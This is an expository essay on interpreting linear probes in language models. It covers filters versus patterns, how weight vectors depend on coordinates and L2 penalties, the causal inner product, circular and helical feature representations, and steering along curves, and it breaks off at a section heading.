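A probe has to respond to a concept and ignore everything else that varies between inputs. The weights that do both best may point well away from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. On this view, the weight vector is an instrument for reading the concept, and its direction depends as much on that other variation as on the concept.

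The argument comes from neuroimaging, where researchers train linear classifiers on recordings from many sensors and often take a large weight as a sign that the sensor picks up the brain activity under study. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned that a sensor can have a large weight without picking up that activity, or a small weight even though it does. They give the example of a surgeon, who has to know where a signal originates before removing tissue and could cut in the wrong place by relying on classifier weights. By contrast, the weights are suitable for a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate, because it only has to extract the signal accurately.

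### Filters and patterns

The simplest example from Haufe and colleagues has two sensors. One records a brain signal s plus a strong heartbeat d, so x_1 = s + d. The other records only the heartbeat, so x_2 = d. Subtracting the second reading from the first gives s exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). Both sensors get equally large weights, although only the first records the brain signal. The second is useful because it shows how much heartbeat to subtract, and its negative weight doesn't mean that the brain signal lowers its reading.

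When the signal s rises by one, the first reading rises by one and the second stays the same. This change, (1, 0), differs from the weights, (1, −1). Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter and the change a pattern. A pattern belongs to a forward model, which describes how the signal produces the measurements, while a filter belongs to a backward model, which recovers the signal from them.

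For a probe on a language model, the coordinates of the activation correspond to the sensors. The weight vector is the filter, and the pattern is the shift in the activation that accompanies the concept. Any other property of the text, such as topic, length or style, can have the same effect as the heartbeat, particularly in a model that stores its concepts in superposition, along overlapping directions.

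### Two Gaussian classes

We can calculate exactly how far the two vectors differ in a standard case. Suppose the activations with the concept have mean μ_1, those without it have mean μ_0, and both groups have Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with the same covariance matrix S. The diagonal entries of S are the variances of the coordinates, and the other entries measure how much each pair of coordinates vary together. Let m = μ_1 − μ_0 be the difference in means.

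The density of a Gaussian at h is proportional to exp(−½(h − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(h − μ)), where the raised T turns a column of numbers into a row so that the product is a single number. If π_1 and π_0 are the proportions of the two groups, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of the concept:

ln(P(concept | h) / P(no concept | h)) = ln(π_1/π_0) − ½(h − μ_1)ᵀS⁻¹(h − μ_1) + ½(h − μ_0)ᵀS⁻¹(h − μ_0).

Multiplying out the brackets produces the term hᵀS⁻¹h twice, with opposite signs, so it cancels. What remains is linear in h:

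(S⁻¹m)·h + b, with b = ln(π_1/π_0) − ½μ_1ᵀS⁻¹μ_1 + ½μ_0ᵀS⁻¹μ_0.

The log-odds have the same form as a probe score, so with enough data, logistic regression gives w = S⁻¹m. These log-odds are for the researcher's label and may not measure the model's confidence. Multiplying both sides by S gives Sw = m, so anyone who knows the scatter S can recover the difference in means m from the weight vector. If the two groups scatter differently, the quadratic terms in h no longer cancel and the best boundary is curved.

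Take two coordinates, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.8, and let the concept shift only the first, so that m = (1, 0). Then

w = S⁻¹m = (1, −0.8)/0.36 ≈ (2.78, −2.22).

The second coordinate has the same average with and without the concept, and on its own it gives no information about which group an activation belongs to. Yet its weight is 80 per cent as large as the first coordinate's, so the angle between w and m is about 39 degrees.

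The second coordinate has a nonzero weight because it predicts the noise in the first. The two are correlated, so when the second coordinate is 1, noise has probably raised the first by 0.8. Computing h_1 − 0.8h_2 removes this predictable part and reduces the variance of the noise from 1 to 0.36, while the gap between the two groups stays at 1. The groups are then 1.67 standard deviations apart instead of 1. If they are equally common, classifying along w is about 80 per cent accurate, compared with about 69 per cent along m.

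As an example of this correction, let the group means be (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0), and let the activation be h = (0.5, 1). The first coordinate equals the average for texts with the concept, and on its own it would give the concept a probability of 62 per cent. But the second coordinate suggests that noise added 0.8 to the first, and subtracting this leaves −0.3. The full probe score is −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of 30 per cent.

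A filter can also give its largest weight to a coordinate that carries no information about the concept. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, one channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the label and the other has a correlation of 0.04, no more than chance. The best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the label.

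The vectors w and m point the same way only if S scales m without turning it. This always happens when the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, it would also happen if the concept moved both coordinates equally, because S only scales m = (1, 1). The angle between w and m is always below 90 degrees, since w·m = mᵀS⁻¹m is positive. Moving an activation along w therefore also moves it along m, but if the two directions differ, it adds a change that the concept doesn't normally produce.

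### From the filter back to the pattern

In practice nobody knows S, but the covariance of all the activations together, Σ, will do. For a single probe, Haufe and colleagues prove that the matching pattern is

a = Σw / Var(w·h),

where the denominator is the variance of the probe score. Σ contains the scatter within the groups and also the gap between them: Σ = S + π_1π_0 mmᵀ. The extra part doesn't spoil the conversion, because multiplying it by w gives another vector along m. In the example Σw is (1.69, 0), and dividing by the variance of the score gives a = (0.36, 0). When the score rises by one, the first coordinate rises by 0.36 on average and the second doesn't change.

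Σw is also the covariance of each coordinate with the probe score. If the probe was fitted by least squares, this is proportional to the covariance of each coordinate with the label, and so to the difference in class means. Haufe and colleagues conclude that such a classifier improves prediction but makes the result no easier to interpret than comparing the coordinates one at a time. In that case, a researcher who wants the pattern can subtract one class mean from the other without fitting a probe.

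Haufe and colleagues tested the distinction on simulated recordings from 64 sensors in a square grid. The signal appeared in two corners and made up 10 per cent of the data. A distractor made up 60 per cent and appeared in one of those corners and in a third corner, where there was no signal. The remaining 30 per cent was noise. Over 100 data sets, they compared the true pattern of the signal with logistic-regression weights and with the patterns computed from those weights.

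| Method | Correlation of weights with true pattern | Correlation of recovered patterns |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.44 | 0.96–0.99 |
| L1 penalty (favours zero weights) | 0.65 | 0.96–0.99 |
| L2 penalty (favours small weights) | 0.76 | 0.96–0.99 |

All the filters had large weights in the corner that contained only the distractor. These weights appeared in every repetition, and a significance test would have found them different from zero. So getting the same weights after retraining a probe is not evidence that they show where the concept is. Penalties helped, but a filter with few non-zero weights may still extract a signal that appears in many channels. Neuroscientists now use the conversion in ordinary data analysis. For example, *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to decoders of magnetic brain recordings.

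The angle between the two vectors is larger in language models than the 39 degrees in the example. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took activations from a model's step-by-step solutions and inserted each one into a run where the same model had to answer the question immediately. They labelled each activation by whether inserting it led to the right answer, then trained 150 probes to predict this label. The probes covered 25 tasks and three layers each of two open-weights models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

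The median cosine similarity between the weight vector and the pattern was 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen, or angles of about 73 and 77 degrees. Random vectors in such large spaces would be even closer to perpendicular, so the weight vectors are slightly aligned with the pattern. The pattern and the difference in means had a median cosine similarity of 0.99, which mostly confirms the algebra, since the two would be exactly parallel for a least-squares probe.

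Mehrafarin and Konstas also fitted each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two versions that differed most. The median cosine for this pair was 0.82 for Llama's weight vectors and 0.84 for Qwen's, compared with 0.99 for the patterns. The weight vectors differed this much even though any two versions shared most of their training data. Their label is unusual, so the angle for a concept such as "French" has to be measured separately.

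A pattern isn't necessarily the concept direction, which is the shift that occurs when the concept changes and all else stays fixed. If most of the French texts in a data set are legal documents and the English ones are not, the pattern also includes the difference between legal and ordinary writing. Haufe and colleagues concede that no method they discuss can separate processes that occur together. A pattern can mislead only by including things that accompany the label in the data, whereas a filter can also give large weights to coordinates with no statistical relation to the label. A pattern also depends on how well the probe extracts the signal, so a pattern from an inaccurate probe deserves little trust.

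### Two kinds of vector

The 39-degree angle between w and m depends on the coordinates as well as the data. Doubling every activation's first coordinate and leaving the second unchanged loses no information, but the difference in means becomes (2, 0). Keeping the same scores requires halving the probe's first weight, so w becomes (1.39, −2.22). The angle between the two vectors is now 58 degrees, though the classifier makes the same decisions.

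Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, build their argument on this difference. Let an invertible matrix A change the coordinates, so that h' = Ah. A displacement v, meaning a vector that one adds to an activation, becomes Av. A probe must keep its scores, so its new weights w' have to satisfy w'·(Ah) = w·h for every h. Since w'·(Ah) equals (Aᵀw')·h, this requires Aᵀw' = w, or

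w' = A⁻ᵀw,

where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of the transpose. A displacement and a weight vector are both lists of, say, 4,096 numbers, but they are different kinds of object. One says how an activation changes, and the other is a rule for turning an activation into a number. The dot product w·v keeps its value in all coordinates, because it is the change in the probe score when an activation moves by v. In the example w·m is 2.78 before and after the doubling.

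Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, any rule that turns weight vectors into displacements without depending on the choice of coordinates must turn every weight vector into zero. For example, suppose w = (1, 0), so that the score is the first coordinate, and the rule matches this probe with the displacement (1, 0). If we change coordinates by adding the first coordinate to the second, every score stays the same and the probe's weights are still (1, 0), but the displacement becomes (1, 1). The rule would have to match the same weights with two different displacements.

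Matching a displacement to a probe requires an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles. If the inner product of a and b is aᵀMb for some symmetric matrix M, the displacement v that matches a probe with weights w satisfies vᵀMh = w·h for every h, so v = M⁻¹w. Researchers who add a probe's weights to the residual stream are using the ordinary dot product, usually without saying so, which makes M the identity matrix and gives v = w. The conversion in Haufe and colleagues corresponds, up to length, to M = Σ⁻¹, which gives v = Σw. Both are legitimate inner products, and they give different directions.

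Some changes of coordinates leave the model's behaviour unchanged. When such a change is a rotation A of the residual stream, it also preserves the angle between a weight vector and a displacement, because A⁻ᵀ equals A and both vectors rotate together. Attention heads allow a much wider range of changes. How much a head attends to each position depends on the dot product of a query q and a key k, two vectors computed from the stream. Multiplying every query by an invertible matrix Λ and every key by Λ⁻ᵀ preserves these dot products, and therefore the model's behaviour, but can change the angles among the keys. Yao and colleagues therefore argue that these angles depend on how the model's parameters are written down, not on the function the model computes. The rotary position encoding used in many models restricts the choice of Λ but still leaves some freedom.

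Training produces one particular set of parameters, and Yao and colleagues agree that the angles in that set are real facts about it. But they say that anyone who draws a more general conclusion must first show that the angles are stable across training runs. As an example of current practice, they cite 2024 work by Bhalla and colleagues, which adds both probe weights and steering vectors to activations and compares their directions by cosine similarity. The comparison requires only a way to measure angles, but adding the weights also requires a scale of length.

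A transformer's own weights include vectors that read, as a probe's weight vector does, and vectors that are displacements. A neuron's input weights and the unembedding vectors read, while a neuron's output weights are a displacement. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons whose weights resemble their probe for place or date, but only a match with a neuron's input weights compared the probe with another vector that reads; a match with the output weights compared it with a displacement. A good probe might coincide with a vector that the model itself uses to read and still point in a different direction from the one in which the model writes the concept.

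### What an L2 penalty chooses

When fitting most probes, researchers also choose a measure of length by adding an L2 penalty proportional to |w|², the sum of the squared weights. The penalty is hard to avoid, because with 100 examples and 4,096 coordinates the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse and S⁻¹m can't be computed from the data.

For a least-squares probe on the two Gaussian groups, a penalty of strength α changes the direction from S⁻¹m to

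(S + αI)⁻¹m,

where I is the identity matrix. When α is small this is nearly the filter. When α is large S hardly matters, and the direction approaches m. A logistic probe has the same limit under a very strong penalty. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, the penalty turns the weight vector gradually from one to the other.

| Penalty α | Direction of w | Angle to m | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
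| 0 | (1, −0.80) | 39° | 80% |
| 1 | (1, −0.40) | 22° | 76% |
| 3 | (1, −0.20) | 11° | 72% |
| 9 | (1, −0.08) | 5° | 70% |
| very large | (1, 0) | 0° | 69% |

This probably explains part of the simulation result above, where the L2 penalty brought the weights closest to the true pattern. It also means two researchers who probe the same activations with different penalties can report different directions for the same concept without either making a mistake. Researchers usually choose the penalty based on accuracy on held-out examples, and the direction they get is a side effect of that choice.

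The penalty also depends on the coordinates, because rescaling them changes |w|². Doubling the second coordinate of every activation, refitting with α = 1 and converting the weights back gives (1, −0.64), which is at 33 degrees to m instead of 22. This is a different classifier, whereas refitting without a penalty would have given the same classifier in other units. Yao and colleagues state that an L2-penalised fit gives the same classifier only under rotations, reflections and shifts of the activations, which are the changes that preserve distances.

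Standardising the activations therefore changes the effect of the penalty. Mehrafarin and Konstas standardise so that the penalty applies equally to all coordinates and a few highly variable ones can't dominate the probe. But a very strong penalty then leads to a different direction from m. In the original activations, this direction is m with each coordinate divided by its variance, which differs from both the filter and the pattern. Some researchers also remove all correlations between the coordinates, which is called whitening. In whitened coordinates S is the identity, so the penalty shortens the weight vector without turning it. The filter and the difference in means coincide in these coordinates, but they differ again when converted back to the original ones.

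### The causal inner product

If matching a probe with a displacement requires an inner product, the right one might be found in the model. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, look for it at the last layer. They give the hypothesis two formal versions. The version for the vectors of output words corresponds to measuring a concept with a probe, and the version for the activations that contexts produce corresponds to changing the concept by steering.

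At the last layer, the difference between two unembedding vectors, such as u_king − u_queen, can be used to read the activation h, because its dot product with h gives the log-odds between the two words. Park and colleagues average such differences over many pairs of words that differ in one concept to get a vector that measures that concept. A steering vector should instead change the odds of a male word against a female one without changing the odds of French against English.

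Suppose the measuring vectors for gender and language are g = (1, 0) and l = (0.6, 0.8). Adding g to the activation raises the gender log-odds by g·g = 1, but it also raises the language log-odds by g·l = 0.6, so the model becomes more likely to answer in French. The vector v = (1, −0.75) changes gender alone, because v·g = 1 and v·l = 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The steering vector for gender therefore differs from the measuring vector and depends on which other concepts should stay fixed. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) includes the requirement that steering change only the target concept, under the name causal selectivity, in its definition of a linear representation.

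Gender and language can vary independently, since a word can be English or French and male or female in any combination. Park and colleagues call such concepts causally separable. They define a causal inner product as one under which the measuring vectors of all causally separable concepts are perpendicular. If this inner product has the form uᵀMv, and g and l are the measuring vectors for gender and language, then gᵀMl = 0. The ordinary dot product of Mg and l is therefore zero, so steering with Mg changes gender without changing language. The same matrix M turns every concept's measuring vector into its steering vector.

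We can also choose coordinates in which this inner product is the ordinary dot product. The softmax depends only on dot products between activations h and unembedding vectors u. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* points out that replacing u by A(u − u_0), for any fixed vector u_0, and h by A⁻ᵀh leaves all the model's probabilities unchanged. If AᵀA = M, the measuring vector and the steering vector become the same vector in the new coordinates, which is a direct reply to the claim that a probe only reads.

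To find M, Park and colleagues assume that causally separable concepts take independent values in a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. With one further choice of scale, they get M = C⁻¹, where C is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. Their steering vector is then C⁻¹w, while the pattern of Haufe and colleagues is proportional to Σw. The two have the same direction for every probe only if Σ is proportional to C⁻¹, which neither argument guarantees. This would mean that the activations vary most in the directions where the word vectors vary least.

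The experiments used Llama 2. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, Park and colleagues found linear representations for concepts such as male versus female, English versus French, and country versus capital, but not for the relation between a thing and its parts. The vectors were nearly perpendicular when the concepts were causally separable. The method also requires pairs of words that differ only in the concept of interest, and Lee and colleagues note that many concepts have no such pairs. For example, "Golden Gate Bridge" has no counterpart the way "king" has "queen".

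The coordinate argument also shows why the theorems are hard to extend beyond the last layer. At the last layer, the model applies a fixed set of linear functions to the activation, one for each token in the vocabulary, and C describes how these functions vary. A middle layer, such as layer 15 of 32, has no such set. Many attention heads and neurons read the activation there, and their outputs pass through further non-linear steps before they affect a word. Someone probing a middle layer could use C from the output, the covariance of the activations, or the ordinary dot product, but each choice would match the same probe with a different displacement.

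The near-perpendicular vectors are weaker evidence than they seem. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique by Golechha and colleagues, reports that the geometry Park and colleagues describe occurs "practically everywhere, even at places they should not". Using C⁻¹ as the inner product amounts to whitening the word vectors. In a whitened space with so many dimensions, vectors for arbitrary groups of words are nearly perpendicular, whether or not the groups stand for causally separable concepts.

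Park and colleagues later studied concepts that contain other concepts. They found that the step from "animal" to "mammal" is nearly perpendicular to the vector for "animal", and that this no longer holds when a random concept replaces "animal". Lee and colleagues respond that a random concept was almost certain to give this result. If the vectors for "mammal" and a random concept r are nearly perpendicular, then (mammal − r)·r is close to −|r|², which is never zero, so the step from r to "mammal" is not perpendicular to r.

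The algebra still holds despite these objections. Given an inner product, every probe has a matching displacement, and stating the inner product is better than using the ordinary dot product by default. But perpendicular concept vectors don't show that C⁻¹ is the right choice, because whitening would produce them anyway. A more informative test is to add C⁻¹w to an activation and check whether the model's behavior changes, as predicted, with respect to one concept but not the concepts separable from it.

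## The view that a concept can need more than one direction

An inner product pairs each weight vector with one displacement, but some researchers think many concepts need more than one such pair. The values of a concept such as the day of the week may lie on a plane, a curve or a curved surface in activation space. In that case, a single weight vector measures position along only one direction.

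### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle of radius 1, in calendar order, with Monday at (1, 0). Neighbouring days are 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees apart. By symmetry, the best probe for separating Monday from the other days has the weight vector (1, 0), so each day's score before adding the bias is the cosine of its angle from Monday.

| Days | Angle from Monday | Score |
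|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 51.4° | 0.62 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | 102.9° | −0.22 |
| Thursday, Friday | 154.3° | −0.90 |

With a bias of −0.8, only Monday has a positive score, so the probe is perfectly accurate. The difference in means also points along (1, 0), so the weight vector and the pattern agree. But the scores don't capture the order of the days, because Tuesday and Sunday have the same score even though one follows Monday and the other precedes it. Distinguishing them requires a second direction, (0, 1), along which Tuesday scores 0.78 and Sunday −0.78.

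Training a probe for each day of the week produces seven weight vectors that all lie in the same plane, so their directions are not independent. For example, Tuesday's vector plus Sunday's is 1.25 times Monday's. If activations were sums of separate day concepts, a text about both Tuesday and Sunday would look like a text strongly about Monday.

Steering in a straight line also misses the days in between. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), which is 0.22 from the centre and about 0.8 from the nearest day, whereas the route around the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. No single vector moves every day forward by one, either. The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday gives (−1.28, 1.22), which is closer to Thursday than to any other day and slightly turned towards Wednesday. The step from "man" to "woman" was nearly the same for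 every pair of words, but moving each day forward by one requires a rotation.

### Circles in trained models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for concepts that trained language models represent with more than one direction. To distinguish these from combinations of simpler concepts, they excluded pairs of independent quantities, such as latitude and longitude, and sets of alternatives that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. They call a concept irreducible if no rotation and shift of the coordinates splits it in either of these ways.

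Real data seldom meet this definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two indices to measure how close the data come. The first is the mutual information between the two coordinates, which is how much knowing one helps predict the other, taken at the rotation that makes it smallest. The second is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a line. On a unit circle, if the first coordinate is near 1, the second must be near 0, and no narrow band contains most of the points.

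To find candidates, Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Two dictionary vectors are enough to span the plane containing a circle, but training penalises every vector in use, so the penalty is lower if many vectors are spread around the circle and only the one nearest to each point is used. They therefore grouped dictionary vectors with high cosine similarity and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 small, the groups for days, months and years of the twentieth century formed circles in the right order, as did the groups for days and months in Mistral 7B. The three GPT-2 groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combination of the two indices. Few other groups had an interpretable shape, and Engels and colleagues don't know whether this is due to the models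 or the search method.

They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right despite having the circles, so a model can have a circle in its activations without being able to calculate with it.

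Engels and colleagues reduced the activation at the day's token to its five principal components, the directions along which it varies most, and fitted a linear map from these to the day's position on a circle. They then moved the activation to another day's position and set the rest of it to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. In Mistral, they also tried positions inside and outside the circle, and the results suggest that the model uses the angle to determine the day.

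A linear map from five coordinates to two can bring seven points much closer to a circle whether or not they form one. Engels and colleagues largely addressed this concern with a second experiment, which repeated the intervention in the plane that the sparse autoencoder had found without any labels for days. In layer 8 of Mistral, this shifted the difference between the old and new answers' logits to −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the plane fitted with labels (lower is better). When they applied both layer-8 planes to layer 6, the unlabelled plane still gave −2.32, while the labelled one no longer had an effect (0.03).

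### Numbers on a spiral

Numbers have a size, which suggests a line, but their last digits repeat. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found both kinds of structure in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They model the activation for a number a between 0 and 99 as a fixed matrix C times the list

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

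A circle combined with a steady rise makes a helix, and this is a helix with four circles that share one line. Different probes on the same activation would each find a different part of the helix. A probe for size would find mainly the line. A probe for even numbers would find the circle with period 2. That circle has only two points, because cos(πa) is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, so parity needs just one direction. A probe for the last digit would need the circle with period 10.

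Circles are useful for addition because turning by two angles adds them. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. Their sum is 432 degrees, which is 72 degrees past a full turn and corresponds to 2, the last digit of 12. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, attention heads in GPT-J, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both numbers to the last token. The feed-forward sublayers in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for the sum, and later feed-forward sublayers turn it into an answer.

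To test the helix, they gave GPT-J the sum a′ + b, where a′ differs from a, and replaced the activation at a′ with the helix's value for a. They then measured how much the logit of the answer to a + b rose.

| Replacement | Addition | Multiplying by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The real activation for a | 8.34 | 7.86 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 5.16 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 | 4.85 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 | 6.65 |
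| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 | 4.84 |

The helix does better than nine principal components on addition but worse on multiplication by 1.5, so GPT-J probably represents numbers in other ways too. Leaving out the line, the part of the representation that looks most like a direction for size, makes little difference to addition, although the circle with period 100 also distinguishes small numbers from large ones.

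### Why a representation might curve

A concept can lie on a curve even when its values have a simple order. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) explain this by what a later layer can compute with a dot product. Suppose a concept's value z runs from 0 to 1. If the activation contains only z, a linear probe can compute only az + b, and no threshold separates the middle values from both ends. If the activation contains both z and z², its values lie on a curve, and a probe can compute z − z² − 0.2, which is positive only when z is between about 0.28 and 0.72. A curve through more dimensions lets later layers pick out more kinds of range, such as the 1950s.

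The same argument explains why linear probes work on curved representations. If a dot product with the representation can compute z, a linear probe recovers z, however the representation curves in other directions.

Modell and colleagues call the set of activation directions that a concept occupies a representation manifold, and they ask what distance on it means. They assume that each value z of the concept has its own unit vector and that the vector changes continuously with z. For nearby values at distance d, they also assume that the cosine similarity is some function g(d²) that falls as d grows. Two unit vectors u and v satisfy |u − v|² = 2 − 2cos(u, v), and for small d the cosine is about 1 + g′(0)d². Therefore

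|u − v| ≈ √(−2g′(0)) · d.

Adding up many small steps shows that length along the curve is proportional to distance in the concept, though straight-line length need not be. In the seven-day example, the route around the circle from Monday to Thursday is three times as long as the one from Monday to Tuesday, but the straight line is only 2.25 times as long.

Modell and colleagues tested this on years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small. The years followed the curve in almost perfect order, but distance along it did not match the number of years between them, because later years were further apart. Measuring time as log(2019 − year), with 2019 being the year GPT-2 was released, raised the correlation between distance along the curve and distance in time to 0.99. They chose this scale after calendar years had failed to fit, so the result is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. They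 also plotted the day and month circles from Mistral in three dimensions and found that both bend into the third dimension. The flat circles are therefore partly a result of plotting only two dimensions.

### Steering along the curve

The chord from Monday to Thursday has a counterpart in a real model. Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B sequences of random numbers drawn from normal distributions. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution, with roughly the right mean and spread. They treat this prediction as the model's posterior, its belief about the distribution given the numbers so far. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations formed a smooth but strongly curved line.

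A softmax probe with one row for each mean identified the mean of held-out sequences with accuracy 0.87 at the first layer and 0.99 at the last. Sarfati and colleagues describe the rows as tiling the curve, with each row suited to one stretch of it. They could estimate the row for 350 from the rows on either side without retraining. But a probe that separates 300 from 350 was less accurate at separating other neighbouring means the further those means were from 300 and 350, so a single direction for "larger mean" works only locally.

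They then tried to move the mean of the model's belief from 300 to 500. Adding half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300 moved the activation along a straight line, but by the time the predictions had a mean of 500, their spread was much too large. Moving the activation along a curve fitted through the averages for the intermediate means produced predictions close to the intended distribution. Steering with the difference between two probe rows also distorted the predictions. Combining the rows to follow the curve kept the spread steady, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

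The straight line may lead towards a state of uncertainty between two means, rather than the confident estimate of 500 that the researcher wanted. This could explain the excess spread, since the model's predictions also became much broader when a sequence switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to one of 700, and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The experiments cover only numerical sequences, in which the concept varies continuously by design, and Sarfati and colleagues leave open how far the result extends to ordinary language.

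### Whether anything lies between the days

Steering along a curve makes sense only if the points between the known values mean something. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that they do. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, which suggests that the circle represents continuous time.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but interpreted them differently. Exact clock times turned the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similarly small shifts. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the day halfway to its neighbour along the ring changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally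 large move along a "late minus early" direction outside the plane of the ring changed it by one to two hours. Llama apparently represents the time of day along other directions, almost perpendicular to the plane of the ring.

Uncertainty between two days doesn't fill the gaps either. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed close to the line from the centre to one of the two days. When the sentence gave both days equal weight, the activation was 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre than when the sentence was definite about one day. In ordinary web text the days were widely scattered, mostly because the preceding words shifted all seven days together. Subtracting this common shift left seven separate clusters.

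Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven discrete states arranged in a circle. Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues had reported in 2026 that steering along a weekday curve in a late layer changes the output smoothly. But when Gupta and colleagues steered in layer 2, the output changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly between days. The distinct names of the days partly explain this pattern. Days are also discrete, so a continuous concept such as colour would be a fairer test of whether models use the space between known values. Gupta and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Feucht and colleagues as evidence that a model can have a circular representation without using it for the calculation.

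### Linear without being one-dimensional

In a 2024 note for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah, who helped popularise the linear representation hypothesis, responded to the circles by separating two claims that the earlier wording had combined. The first is that concepts are one-dimensional. The second is that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, which requires that concepts combine by addition and that a concept becomes more intense as its vector gets longer. Olah considers the second claim much more important. A circle can satisfy it if each point lies on a ray from the origin and moving outwards along that ray intensifies the value it represents. Engels and colleagues accept this distinction and dispute only the claim that every concept is one-dimensional.

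Yao and colleagues reach a similar position from their work on changes of coordinates. Any invertible linear change of coordinates maps lines to lines and planes to planes, so a two-dimensional concept is as well defined as a one-dimensional one. The roundness of the circle is less well defined, because the same change can stretch it into an ellipse.

The wider definition still excludes some possibilities. Sarfati and colleagues measured how the activation shifts when only the mean changes and when only the spread changes, then added the two shifts to predict the activation when both change. The predictions did not match the real activations, so mean and spread do not combine by addition. One could treat them together as a single two-dimensional concept, but if researchers define a larger concept every time addition fails, the hypothesis excludes very little.

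Olah points out that a researcher looking for one predefined property, as in probing, will still find a direction for it. On this account the probe for Monday is legitimate, but its vector supports fewer conclusions. If the circle is continuous, infinitely many rays pass through it, none of them special, and the researcher's label determines which one the probe finds. Olah suggested that such continuity would favour treating the days as one multidimensional concept, for example if "midnight on Tuesday" lay between Tuesday and Wednesday. The results of Gupta and colleagues are evidence against continuity for weekdays, and they make the seven named days special. This partly restores the reading of each day as a single vector, though the seven vectors still share a plane.

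The score also becomes ambiguous. On the unit circle, a score of 0.62 could come from Tuesday at full strength or from Monday at 62 per cent of full strength, and models vary in how far from the centre they place a day. The day can still be identified after the Monday direction is removed. With the first coordinate set to zero, the seven days still have seven different values of the second, and Monday lies at 0, between Thursday and Friday.

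### Concepts that have looked one-dimensional

Many concepts have so far seemed to need only one direction. The examples below come mostly from the survey by Lee and colleagues.

| Concept | Models | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | GPT-2 small, Pythia | Linear probes and steering |
| Gender, plural, English–French, country–capital | Llama 2 7B | Nearly the same vector for many word pairs |
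| Latitude, longitude, release dates | Llama 2, Pythia | Linear probes about as accurate as non-linear ones |
| "Mine" or "yours" in Othello | Othello-GPT | Linear probes and edits to the board |
| The Golden Gate Bridge | Claude 3 Sonnet | One sparse-autoencoder vector that steers the output |

The survey also lists truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy, although other researchers describe truth as a two-dimensional subspace.

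Most of these tests could not have revealed a second dimension. A concept with two values has two average activations, and a straight line passes through any two points. Days of the week would also look one-dimensional if a test compared only Monday with Thursday, and steering between the two could work in both directions. The word pairs are a stricter test because they check whether the same vector works for many different words, and no single vector would turn every day into the next. For latitude and dates, a linear probe can predict well even if the representation is curved, as Modell and colleagues' argument shows.

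A direct test needs at least three values of the concept. For sentiment, one could compare the average activations for negative, neutral and positive reviews of similar length and subject. If the three averages lie close to a line, with neutral in the middle, one direction may be enough. If the neutral average lies well off the line through the other two, a probe trained only on positive and negative reviews will miss that displacement, however accurate it is.

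## Whether high probe accuracy shows that a concept is represented

Most claims that a model represents a concept begin with an accurate probe. For example, a probe might classify the sentiment of 95 per cent of film reviews correctly. To represent sentiment, the model must have computed it and stored it in some form of its own. But a probe could also recover sentiment from the activations of a model that had merely copied the words of the review into them. A probe can be accurate even though the model does not represent the concept, because the activations have more dimensions than there are examples, the probe rather than the model has learned the task, large networks make many things linearly decodable without having learned them, or the labels correlate with something other than the concept.

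### More dimensions than examples

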